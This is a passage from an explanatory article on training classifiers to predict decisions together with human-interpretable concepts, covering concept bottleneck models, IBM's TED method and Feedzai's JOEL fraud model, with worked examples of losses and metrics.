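# Training classifiers to predict decisions together with the concepts that justify them

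## Decisions, concepts and how both are scored

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category, such as a payment to "fraudulent" or "legitimate", or a photograph to a species of bird. Engineers train it on past cases for which they already have the right answer, called the label. An ordinary classifier outputs a decision, often with a score, but no reasons. A smaller group of classifiers also outputs reasons in the form of concepts, which are named properties that an expert would use to justify the decision, such as "suspicious payment" or "striped chest". Because people can recognise these properties, they can correct the concepts a classifier outputs.

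The idea is fairly old. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cites systems from 2009 that used such concepts to recognise faces and animals but were soon overtaken in accuracy by ordinary neural networks. A newer, more ambitious claim is that a network can be taught the concepts with little or no loss of accuracy, and that this may even improve both the decision and the explanation.

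### The fraud analyst's screen

Several of these systems come from work on payment fraud. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online merchant screens its orders. A model gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically accepts orders below 500 (about 82% of them), rejects those above 617 (about 3%) and sends the rest to human analysts. An analyst looks at the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history, then approves the order, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague.

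In part of the experiment, analysts also saw an explanation of the score, which listed the six input features that had moved it most, with red for those that pushed it toward fraud and green for those that pushed it away. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 orders under each condition. They took 79 seconds on average with the order data alone and 51 with the score added. Adding the feature lists raised the average to between 58 and 67 seconds, without significantly improving accuracy or reducing the money lost to wrong decisions. Lists of randomly chosen features did about as well as the real ones.

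*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier test with the same analysts, using a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent. Accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57 to 60% with the score and six of the model's 111 features. The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether the score helps accuracy. The feature lists did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount in either experiment.

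Concepts may do better than lists of features and weights. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a fraud model called JOEL, argues that such lists are too specific and too technical for people who know fraud but not machine learning. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the feature "MCC=7801", a raw merchant category code, with the concept "Suspicious payment". With a concept such as "suspicious billing shipping", the analyst also knows to check whether the two addresses match and whether either is malformed. This argument is based on how analysts work. Neither experiment displayed concepts, so the results leave open whether concepts would succeed where feature lists failed.

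### Two tasks, two architectures, one loss

To train such a classifier, engineers need triples. Belém and colleagues write the dataset as

$$\mathcal{D}=\{(x^{(i)},\,y_D^{(i)},\,y_E^{(i)})\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

where $x$ is the input (the numbers that describe an order), $y_D$ is the decision label, and $y_E$ is a string of $k$ zeros and ones, one for each concept. Take four concepts: suspicious payment, suspicious email, high speed ordering, good customer history. An order with the concept labels 1, 0, 1, 0 is one in which an expert found a suspicious payment and high speed ordering, and neither of the others.

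Predicting $y_D$ is the decision task, and predicting $y_E$ is the explanation task, which some papers call the explainability or semantic task. Training on concept labels as well as decision labels is called explanation supervision. Each input has exactly one correct decision but can have several correct concepts or none, so the network computes a separate probability for each concept. Decision labels are usually plentiful. For example, a payment firm records which payments turned out to be fraudulent, but few firms record why an analyst judged a payment to be fraudulent.

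There are two common ways to wire the network. Both begin with shared hidden layers that turn $x$ into an intermediate representation $h$. In the parallel architecture, one output layer computes the concepts from $h$ and another computes the decision from $h$, side by side. In the hierarchical architecture, the concept layer computes the concepts from $h$, and the decision layer then takes those predicted concepts as its input:

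$$\text{parallel: } \hat y_E=f_E(h),\;\; \hat y_D=f_D(h) \qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical: } \hat y_E=f_E(h),\;\; \hat y_D=f_D(\hat y_E)$$

General work on multi-task learning (training one network for several tasks) calls the second pattern "cascaded", as in *An Analysis of Multi-Task Architectures for the Hierarchic Multi-Label Problem* (2026). A concept bottleneck model is one whose decision depends on the input only through its predicted concepts.

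Whether a stated concept affects the decision depends on how the model connects the two. In a parallel model, changing "suspicious payment" from 0 to 1 would not change the fraud decision, because no path leads from one output to the other. In a hierarchical model, the decision is computed from the concepts, so the same edit can change it. Some designs give the decision layer both the concepts and the raw input. Editing a concept still has an effect in these designs, but Koh and colleagues point out that information about the same concept can also reach the decision layer directly from the input.

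The hierarchical wiring can make decisions less accurate, because the whole decision must be based on a few numbers. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) measured this for a three-way judgement of pain in sheep from their faces. On a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model that decided from eight concept values scored 0.52, while a network that gave no explanation scored 0.61. The scores varied enough across the five test folds (spreads of 0.08 and 0.05, respectively) that the size of the gap is uncertain. The wiring also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concepts for what their names mean, as Balayan and colleagues acknowledge. The literature on concept leakage covers information that passes through the concept outputs but isn't part of the named concepts.

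Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Belém and colleagues combine the losses of the two tasks with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_D+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_E$$

Suppose the network gives a fraudulent order a fraud probability of 0.8. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, here 0.22. Let the concept loss for the same order be 0.90. With $\alpha=0.7$, the joint loss is 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.42. Most of that comes from the concept loss, so the next update will mostly improve the concept predictions, even though the decision loss has the larger weight. With $\alpha=1$, the concept labels have no effect and the model is trained only on decisions.

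Other papers write the same trade-off as the decision loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, the form Sinha and Zhang (2025) use in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. Up to an overall scale, $\lambda=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so a small $\lambda$ means an $\alpha$ close to 1.

The choice of weight affects both decision and concept scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested four values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 3 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Smaller values gave more accurate decisions, but concept scores fell slightly at the smallest value. A paper that reports one model at one weight therefore shows only one possible combination of the two scores.

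### Three uses for a correction

If the analyst sees that the model has missed a suspicious payment and ticks the box, her correction can become a training label. Balayan and colleagues call this human teaching. The system collects the concepts and decisions that analysts report and updates the network's weights after each batch. These updates can improve or worsen predictions for all later cases, but they don't help with the order she is reviewing.

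The analyst's tick can also change this one decision without changing the model's weights. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, though "test-time correction" describes it better. In an invented example, a hierarchical model computes its fraud score as −2 + 2.5 × (suspicious payment) + 1.5 × (high speed ordering) and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. The network predicts 0.1 for suspicious payment and 0.9 for high speed ordering, so the score is −0.4 and the fraud probability is 40%. When the analyst sets suspicious payment to 1, the score rises to 1.85 and the probability to 86%. If the network makes the same mistake on the next order, she has to correct it again.

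In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) store the correction instead of discarding it, together with the network's internal encoding of the case. When a new case's encoding lies within a set distance of a stored one, the system applies the old correction automatically, again without changing the weights. The system never reuses a correction if this distance is too small, and it wrongly changes cases that were right if the distance is too large.

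In a parallel model, concept labels can affect the decision only during training, through the shared layers, so editing a predicted concept doesn't change it. In a hierarchical model, editing concepts can fix only the decision errors that wrong concepts cause. Steinmann and colleagues note that the decision layer can be wrong even when every concept is right, either because the list of concepts is too short for the task or because the layer has learned a spurious pattern.

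### Measures for decisions and for concepts

Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection. If 40 of 1,040 orders are fraudulent, a program that approves everything is right 96% of the time. Merchants want to catch fraud without turning away too many good customers, and recall at a fixed false positive rate measures how well a model does this. At a fraud-score threshold where the model flags 50 of the 1,000 legitimate orders, the false positive rate is 5%. If the model also flags 24 of the 40 frauds, its recall at that rate is 60%. With a stricter limit of 3%, or 30 legitimate orders, the same model might catch 18 frauds, a recall of 45%. Balayan and colleagues report recall at 3% and Belém and colleagues at 5%, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

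The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose the concept "suspicious email" is present in two orders, which the model scores 0.9 and 0.4, and absent from three, which it scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores for the absent cases, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The order with the concept therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the model tends to give higher scores to orders without the concept. Balayan and colleagues average the AUC over all concepts.

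Belém and colleagues score their explanations by mean average precision (mAP), partly because it does not fix how many concepts an explanation should contain. The concepts for each order are ranked by predicted probability, and precision, the share of concepts so far that are right, is taken at each right concept. If only the first and third concepts are right, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. If a second order has a single right concept in second place, its average precision is 0.5, and the mean over the two orders is 0.67. Some papers instead rank the cases for each concept and average over concepts. The chance level is 0.5 for AUC, but for mAP it depends on how common the concepts are and is close to zero for rare ones.

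An average over concepts can hide a concept that the model never learned. If a concept is absent from 95% of cases, a model that always answers "absent" is 95% accurate on it. In the sheep study, pooled concept accuracy was a seemingly encouraging 0.80. A breakdown by concept showed that the model had lost some accuracy on two very common states in exchange for detecting rare ones that matter clinically. The study recommends reporting each concept's recall alongside how often the concept occurs.

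### What "a better explanation" can mean

When a paper reports that explanations improved, it may mean that they better matched what experts say about the case, better matched what produced the model's decision, or helped readers make better decisions. AUC and mAP on human concept labels measure only agreement with experts.

A model's explanation can match the experts' and still misdescribe its decision. A parallel fraud model, for example, might output "suspicious email" exactly when the analysts do, while its decision layer relies on the IP address. Conversely, the feature "MCC=7801" might be what moved the score but mean nothing to the analyst.

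Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that human-provided labels cannot test faithfulness, because such labels encode what the model *should* have done. They argue that improved user decisions cannot test it either, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation signals an error, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

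*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding, and proposes valuing explanations by the decisions they make possible. That standard is reasonable for an analyst with a queue of orders, but less so for a judge who takes a risk model's stated reasons to be its real reasons, an example from Jacovi and Goldberg. Faithfulness also has no single test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that evaluators must specify which comparisons count and how to combine them, then justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

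Usefulness has to be measured by the decisions people make, rather than by their opinions. In the merchant experiment, analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with one kind of feature list, but their performance did not improve. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly by randomly assigning 705 participants to different levels of support and counting correct classifications. Such studies are rare. According to Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) in *CBM-Bench*, most papers on concept bottleneck models still report little beyond the accuracy of the concepts and of the decision.

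### Why concept labels might help the decision, or hurt it

Learning to predict concepts may improve decisions because the two tasks share useful structure. To recognise high speed ordering, a network must learn an internal measure of how fast orders arrive, and detecting fraud requires that measure too. A network trained only on a few decision labels might never learn it. In Koh and colleagues' bird identification experiment, a parallel model trained with concept labels misidentified 16.2% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% for the decision-only model.

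Training on both tasks could do harm because they share a limited set of weights, and their losses can push those weights in conflicting directions. *PiKE* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is that a conflict occurs when the gradient of one task's loss has a negative inner product with the gradient of the total loss, so a step that lowers the total loss may raise that task's loss. It finds that such conflicts are common in vision models and small language models but rare in the training of large language models. Bird and X-ray classifiers are vision models, so they are at risk of these conflicts.

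Whether sharing a network between tasks helps or hurts depends on the tasks, the network and the training. *Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation* (2019) used two artificial tasks with adjustable relatedness and a network with deliberately limited capacity. When the tasks were unrelated, sharing the whole network gave worse results than splitting it between them. According to *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020), the outcome depends on the network's capacity, the similarity of the tasks' data and the weight on each task. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) reports that the amount of training data also matters.

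A benefit from training with concepts on one dataset is weak evidence for a benefit on another, so each claimed benefit needs its own control. The right control is a decision-only model with the same network size, cases and decision labels. If the model with concepts also trained on more cases, the extra cases alone may explain its better decisions.

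## TED: teaching a model the reasons that people give

*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) introduces Teaching Explanations for Decisions, a method from IBM Research. Engineers attach a reason to every training case, and the model learns to output a decision and a reason together. The paper compares this to a supervisor training a new loan officer. The supervisor goes through past applications and gives the right action for each one with a reason, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". After enough examples, the officer can decide new applications alone and give reasons of the same kind.

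The same team had first proposed the method in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018). Earlier researchers had added people's reasons to training data to make classifiers more accurate, but Codella and colleagues wanted the model to give reasons for new cases as well. They define an explanation as information, beyond the output, that helps a person verify the output. Most methods for explaining a classifier examine a trained model to find out how it reached its decision. TED instead aims to reproduce the reasoning of someone who works in the field, in terms that person would use, whatever the model does internally.

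An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each decision given the case. TED adds a reason $e$ and estimates

$$p(y,e\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid y,x)$$

so the reason depends on the decision as well as on the case. A reason can be a set of concepts, but it can also be a phrase, a code or an image. Codella and colleagues built this in three ways, which differ in how closely they tie the reason to the decision.

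### One class for each decision and reason

The simplest version of TED merges the decision label and the reason label into one. Hind and colleagues illustrate it with eight cancer patients and three treatments. Four patients receive treatment A, two for reason 1 and two for reason 2. Three receive B, two for reason 3 and one for reason 4, and the last receives C for reason 5. The engineer replaces the three treatment labels with five new ones (A1, A2, B3, B4 and C5), trains any standard classifier on them, and splits each prediction back into a treatment and a reason. The classifier can output only treatment-reason pairs that occurred in its training data, so it will never recommend A for a reason that doctors gave only for C.

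The researchers tried this on tic-tac-toe, where a short program could supply both labels. For each of the 4,520 legal unfinished positions, the program takes the first of these rules that applies:

1. Complete three in a row (reason: win).
2. Stop the opponent from completing three in a row (block).
3. Make two in a row with the third square empty (threat).
4. Take an empty square, preferring the centre, then corners, then edges (empty).

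Suppose X holds the top left and top middle squares, O holds the centre and bottom middle, and X is to move. The program labels this position "top right, win". If X also holds the middle right square and it is O's turn, the label is "top right, block". A decision-only network is trained on the same label, "top right", for both positions, while the merged version gives them different classes. Nine squares and four reasons make 36 classes.

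A small network with one hidden layer of 200 units was trained on 90% of the positions and tested on the other 10%. The version trained only on moves chose the right move 96.5% of the time. The version trained on moves and reasons chose the right move 97.4% of the time, and got both the move and the reason right 96.3% of the time. The gain in correct moves is about four positions out of 452. The task is also close to the best case for teaching with reasons, because the reason for each move is the rule that produced it.

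Hind and colleagues then used about 10,000 applications for home equity credit from a public challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The data recorded who fell behind on repayments but gave no reasons, so the researchers generated eight reasons from two short rules. These rules predict repayment with only 72% accuracy. Where the rules and the recorded outcome disagreed, the researchers changed the outcome to fit the rules. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then predicted the altered outcomes with 99.2% accuracy when trained without the reasons and 99.6% when trained with them. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may be artificially high. The model only had to recover two rules, which is much easier than predicting who will repay a loan.

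One weakness of merging is that every extra reason adds a class. In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) raised the number of rule-made reasons for the FICO applications from 9 to more than 30. Random forests stayed close to 100% accurate on both tasks. Logistic regression, a simpler method, predicted decisions up to 3.2 points better than its decision-only version. LightGBM, which also builds decision trees, sometimes did 40 points worse than its decision-only version because it became unstable with so many classes. The effect of adding reasons therefore depended heavily on the learning algorithm.

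### A network with two outputs

Merged classes don't suit reasons that consist of many ratings, such as eleven scores for one photograph. Codella and colleagues used a multi-task network with the parallel architecture for these. In their image experiments, they varied $\lambda$, the weight on the explanation loss.

Nothing in this design forces the two outputs to agree. A loan model of this kind could approve an application and give "insufficient salary" as the reason.

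### Reasons borrowed from similar cases

The remaining version looks up similar past cases. A network converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers (64 in these experiments). For a new case, the system finds the $k$ training cases with the closest embeddings and averages their decisions and their reasons, giving closer neighbours more weight. If the two nearest photographs have quality scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the new photograph gets a score of 0.75. The system averages the neighbours' ratings for lighting or colour in the same way.

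This works only if cases that lie close together are alike in ways that matter to people. Codella and colleagues therefore trained the embedding on pairs of cases, with a loss that pulls similar cases together and pushes different ones apart. For cases $a$ and $b$ with embeddings $f_a$ and $f_b$, the loss for decisions is

$$L_y(a,b)=\begin{cases}1-\cos(f_a,f_b) & \text{if } |y_a-y_b|\le c_1\\[2pt] \max(\cos(f_a,f_b)-m,\;0) & \text{if } |y_a-y_b|>c_2\end{cases}$$

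where the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For photographs, the researchers set $c_1=0.1$, $c_2=0.3$ and $m=0.25$. Take two photographs whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.6. If their quality scores are 0.72 and 0.68, they count as similar, and the loss of 0.4 pulls them closer. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, they count as different, and the loss of 0.35 pushes them apart until the cosine falls to 0.25. Pairs whose scores differ by between 0.1 and 0.3 have no effect.

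The loss for reasons, $L_e$, has the same form but compares the reasons of the two cases. The full loss is $L_y+w\,L_e$, with a weight $w$ of at most 1. An embedding trained with $L_y$ alone can still supply reasons, because the neighbours retrieved with it have reasons attached. It is a useful control because it uses the same lookup and the same kind of loss, so any further improvement from adding $L_e$ must come from teaching the reasons.

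### Photographs, skin lesions and odours

Codella and colleagues tested the last two versions on three public datasets, which cover photographs, skin images and odours. Each photograph has a quality score and eleven attributes, such as good lighting and colour harmony. Each skin image has a diagnosis of melanoma, seborrheic keratosis or benign nevus (an ordinary mole), and a person had sorted the images into 47 groups of similar-looking images. The odour dataset lists about 5,000 chemical features for each of 476 molecules, along with average ratings from 49 people. The decision is how pleasant the molecule smells, and the "reason" is its rating on 19 other qualities, such as sour, musky and burnt.

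The researchers divided the quality and pleasantness scores into three bands, so each accuracy below is for a three-way choice. For the multi-task and neighbour methods, the table shows the best result across the settings tried.

| Dataset | Test cases | Decision-only model | Multi-task model | Neighbours, trained on decisions | Neighbours, trained with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.414 | 0.473 | 0.511 | 0.526 |
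| Skin lesions | 600 | 0.705 | 0.715 | 0.718 | 0.733 |
| Odours | 69 | 0.493 | 0.449 | 0.609 | 0.652 |

Both tasks improved most clearly on the photographs, which had 8,458 training images. At an explanation weight of 1,000, the multi-task network's decision accuracy rose from 0.414 to 0.473. Its average error on the attributes, after rounding each to −1, 0 or 1, was 0.443, against 0.505 for a network trained on attributes alone. Decision accuracy dropped to 0.319 at a weight of 2,500 and 0.318 at 5,000, about what guessing would achieve. The attribute error at 5,000 was also worse than that of the attribute-only network, so it is more likely that training broke down than that the network traded decision accuracy for better explanations. An engineer would need to find a good weight by trial, and 0.473 is the best of six results.

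The neighbour method did better still, but most of its improvement over the decision-only network came from the pairwise loss and the lookup rather than from training on the attributes. Trained on decisions alone, it reached 0.511, nearly ten points above the decision-only network. Adding the attributes to the training raised this to 0.526, or 15 more photographs out of 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce. The error in the attributes it supplied also barely changed, from 0.474 to 0.473.

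*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) lists results for nine explanation weights on the skin lesions. Only one beat the decision-only model, by six images out of 600. The other eight scored between 0.633 and 0.678. Since about 67% of the images show benign moles, a program that always answered "benign nevus" would do about as well as those eight. The neighbour method trained on the groups had the best diagnoses, at 0.733, but its explanations were worse than those of a network trained on the groups alone, naming the right group only 34% of the time compared with 41%.

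Whether reasons helped on the odour data depends on the measure. The multi-task model was a linear regression, so its proper control is the linear decision-only model. The multi-task model placed 31 of the 69 test molecules in the right band, and the control placed 34. Codella and colleagues stress the neighbour method, which got 45 right with reasons and 42 without. It got 45 by copying the single nearest molecule, and 31 when it used 20 neighbours. On the original pleasantness scale of 0 to 100, the linear decision-only model had an average error of 8.6, compared with 9.7 for the best method trained with reasons. The test set is too small for a difference of three molecules to tell us much.

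Adding reasons to the neighbour method's training raised its best decision accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.5 points for the photographs and the skin lesions and by 4.3 points for the odours. This is some evidence that training on reasons can improve decisions, but the gains are small and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance. The evidence for better explanations is weaker, because the only sizeable improvement was on the photographs, and only with the multi-task network.

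### Whether the labels were reasons

None of these datasets contains reasons that experts gave for their decisions, which readers might expect from the loan officer comparison. Codella and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with such reasons were not readily available and that they used existing attributes instead.

*Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation* (2016) reports that its researchers consulted professional photographers before choosing the eleven photographic attributes. According to *Composition and Style Attributes Guided Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2021), five crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave each photograph an overall score and rated its attributes. A worker who gave a photograph a high score and ticked "vivid color" did not say that she liked it because of the colour. Similarly, people may dislike one of the odours because it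 is musky, but a pair of ratings can't show that.

The skin groups are even less like reasons. Codella, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)*, had a non-expert sort the images by appearance within each diagnosis, so that a system could show users similar-looking cases as evidence. Each group is therefore a subdivision of a diagnosis, and a model that predicts the group correctly also predicts the diagnosis correctly. The researchers also tried groups that the non-expert had made from other images without seeing any diagnoses. Those groups slightly lowered the system's AUC for detecting melanoma, from 0.757 to 0.754 with ten neighbours, whereas the groups made within diagnoses raised it to 0.774. A layperson's judgment of which images look alike is evidently a poor guide to disease unless it is combined with a diagnosis.

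Later researchers did collect reasons from experts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a melanoma system from 2024 for which 14 dermatologists explained the diagnoses of 3,611 images. They chose features from a fixed list of dermatological terms and marked where each one appeared. These are fully human concept labels, although the dermatologists were justifying diagnoses they already knew.

Known outcomes can be hard to explain. For example, Hind, Wei and Zhang point out that it is hard to tell from a loan application alone why someone later defaulted. They recommend TED mainly for cases where the same person makes the decision and gives the reason at the same time, so it suits a fraud analyst's judgements better than a record of which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

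### Reasons that a user can check

TED scores an explanation by comparing it with the label in the test data. Even if the labels were perfect, this comparison could not show that the explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. Merging the decision and explanation labels guarantees that "refuse" and "insufficient salary" occur together in the training data, but not that the classifier used the salary to decide. Testing that requires a different method, for example changing the concept and checking whether the decision changes.

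Codella and colleagues accept that their method does not reveal the model's workings, but argue that most users don't need it to. A loan officer who reads "insufficient salary" can look at the salary and judge whether it justifies a refusal. An accurate description of the model's computation might be useless to her. Such descriptions are especially unhelpful when the inputs are thousands of chemical measurements that even specialists can't interpret. The paper also quotes European data protection guidance that companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision "without necessarily always attempting a complex explanation of the algorithms used".

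This reply works well when the reason is easy to check and is enough to settle the decision. Anyone who sees "block" beside a tic-tac-toe move can look at the board and confirm that the move stops a row of three, without needing to know how the network found it. The reply works less well for "colour harmony", which is hard to verify, and for reasons that are true but not decisive. Many applicants with low salaries get loans, so confirming that a salary is low does not confirm that refusing the loan was right.

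A reason that merely matches what a human would say does not serve everyone TED is meant for. Hind and colleagues include among the people who want explanations applicants who want to know whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change to get a different result. Applicants can't learn either from such a reason. If a model gives "insufficient salary" as its reason but in fact relied on the applicant's postcode, a higher salary would not help the applicant, and the stated reason would hide the unfairness. These applicants need a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation that can be checked against the file may be enough for an officer who has the file and makes the final decision herself.

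Hind and colleagues suggest that asking people for reasons when they label training data may expose bias, because they will find a biased decision harder to justify. This effect on labelers is plausible, but none of the TED experiments tested it.

### The cost of asking for reasons

TED requires someone to supply a reason for each training case. Codella and colleagues say that researchers have measured the added work, and that experts often take the same time to give a label with an explanation as to give the label alone. The studies behind this claim only partly support it.

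One of their sources, Zaidan and Eisner's *Modeling Annotators* (2008), in fact reports that explanations "only doubled annotation time". The figure comes from a timing study in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), in which four people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, sometimes also highlighting the phrases that supported their judgement. Highlighting multiplied the time, adjusted for review length, by about 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 for three of them and by 4.5 for the fourth. Another source, *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016), says that highlighting takes "little additional effort", but cites other papers for this.

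Better support comes from *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), for which crowd workers made more than 10,000 judgements of how relevant web pages were to a search. Once workers had experience of the task, giving a rationale added almost no time, and the judgements became more reliable. A person who reads a text to judge it has to find the evidence anyway, which may be why recording it takes so little extra time. But these studies timed students, researchers and crowd workers giving reasons for judgements about text, so they don't establish how long a dermatologist or a fraud analyst needs to go through a list of concepts.

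Whether collecting reasons is worthwhile also depends on what else annotators could do with the time. In the film review study, the highlighted phrases raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% with the largest training set. But if highlighting doubles the time per review, the annotators could have labelled twice as many reviews without it. Zaidan and colleagues only hypothesize that giving reasons is sometimes the better use of an annotator's time.

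Engineers could instead ask for fewer reasons. Hind, Wei and Zhang removed most of the reasons from their training data, trained a model on the rest to predict a reason from the case and its decision, and used it to fill the gaps. With reasons for only 10% of cases, accuracy fell slightly on both tasks for every algorithm except the support vector machine, which was unstable throughout. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* says the drop was probably small because the reasons followed logical rules and so took few examples to learn. The results held up when the researchers added random variation to imitate disagreement between loan officers, but they left reasons given by real people to future work. A reason such as a fraud analyst's "suspicious email" may take many more examples to learn than a rule about debt. The designers of JOEL, who needed concept labels for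 far more payments than analysts could review, got most of them by converting existing fraud rules into concepts.

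## JOEL's design and its training on labels derived from rules

JOEL ("Jointly learned cOncept-based ExpLanations") is a neural network for fraud analysts. Balayan and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2020. It comes from Feedzai, a company that uses machine learning to prevent financial crime. According to Balayan's master's thesis on the same system, *Human-Interpretable Explanations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2020), one of Feedzai's main products is an application in which analysts review suspicious payments. Unlike the TED models, JOEL computes its decision from the concepts it predicts.

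### The review process and the fraud taxonomy

JOEL works on the payments of an online retailer. The retailer's business rules first check every payment for things such as an unusual amount or a blacklisted IP address. A machine-learning model then gives the payment a risk score, and an analyst decides the cases with intermediate scores. Balayan and colleagues want the analyst to see the payment data, the score and a list of concepts. JOEL produces the score and the concepts together.

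With the help of fraud analysts, Balayan and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of the patterns that analysts look for, using short keywords on more than one level. For example, "malformed addresses" and "malformed name" both belong to the broader concept "suspicious billing shipping". The published results cover twelve concepts. Nine point towards fraud: "high speed ordering" and eight that begin with "suspicious" (items, IP, billing shipping, delivery, email, payment, device and customer). The other three ("all details match", "nothing suspicious" and "good customer history") point towards a legitimate payment.

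Most of these concepts are already partial judgments about fraud. Calling an email address suspicious means judging that it makes fraud more likely, whereas a striped chest is a visible feature of a bird, whatever its species. Balayan and colleagues see this overlap between concept and decision as an advantage, because a network that learns the concepts well should also detect fraud well. But the overlap also makes the concepts weaker as independent reasons for the decision. An analyst who reads "suspicious customer" beside a high fraud score knows to examine the customer but isn't told what is wrong.

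### From hidden layers to decision

The selected JOEL model has five hidden layers with 128, 128, 64, 64 and 32 units. The last of them feeds the concept layer, which computes a raw score $z_j$ for each concept $j$ and converts it to a probability $p_j$ with the logistic (sigmoid) function $\sigma$. The decision layer takes the concept layer's outputs and computes the probability of fraud. In their follow-up paper, Belém and colleagues spell out that the decision layer receives the probabilities rather than the raw scores. For a choice between two classes, the calculation comes down to

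$$p_j=\sigma(z_j),\qquad u=b+\sum_j w_j\,p_j,\qquad q=\sigma(u)$$

where $q$ is the probability of fraud, $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$ and $b$ is a constant.

During training, JOEL also uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The dropout rate is 20 to 40% in the hidden layers and 20% in the concept layer, so the decision layer learns to predict decisions with some of the concepts missing.

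The paper reports 32 units in the concept layer and 14 in the decision layer, which doesn't match its twelve concepts and two possible decisions, fraudulent or legitimate. This may be a mistake. But if the concept layer did have 32 units, 20 of them would correspond to no listed concept, and each decision would be based only partly on the listed concepts.

### How both losses train the concept layer

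JOEL's training minimises the sum of a decision loss $\mathcal{L}_D$ and a concept loss $\mathcal{L}_S$. The two losses meet at the concept layer. To see how, let $y$ be 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 for a legitimate one. With cross-entropy as the decision loss, its derivative with respect to $u$ is $q-y$, the error in the fraud probability. The chain rule carries this error back through the decision weight and the sigmoid to each concept's raw score:

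$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}=\underbrace{(q-y)\,w_j\,p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{from the decision loss}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_S}{\partial z_j}}_{\text{from the concept loss}}$$

The hidden layers below receive this combined signal. In a parallel network, the concept layer doesn't receive the first term, so the two losses combine only in the shared hidden layers.

Let $s_j$ be 1 if concept $j$ has a label in this payment and 0 if it doesn't. Balayan and colleagues print the concept loss as

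$$\mathcal{L}_S=-\sum_j s_j\log p_j$$

When $s_j$ is 0, the whole term for that concept disappears. The loss penalises the network for missing a concept that is present, but not for reporting one that is absent. The usual loss for such tasks is binary cross-entropy, which has a second term for absent concepts:

$$\mathcal{L}_S=-\sum_j\left[s_j\log p_j+(1-s_j)\log(1-p_j)\right]$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j-s_j$. The printed version has the same derivative, $-(1-p_j)$, for a present concept, but its derivative is zero for an absent one.

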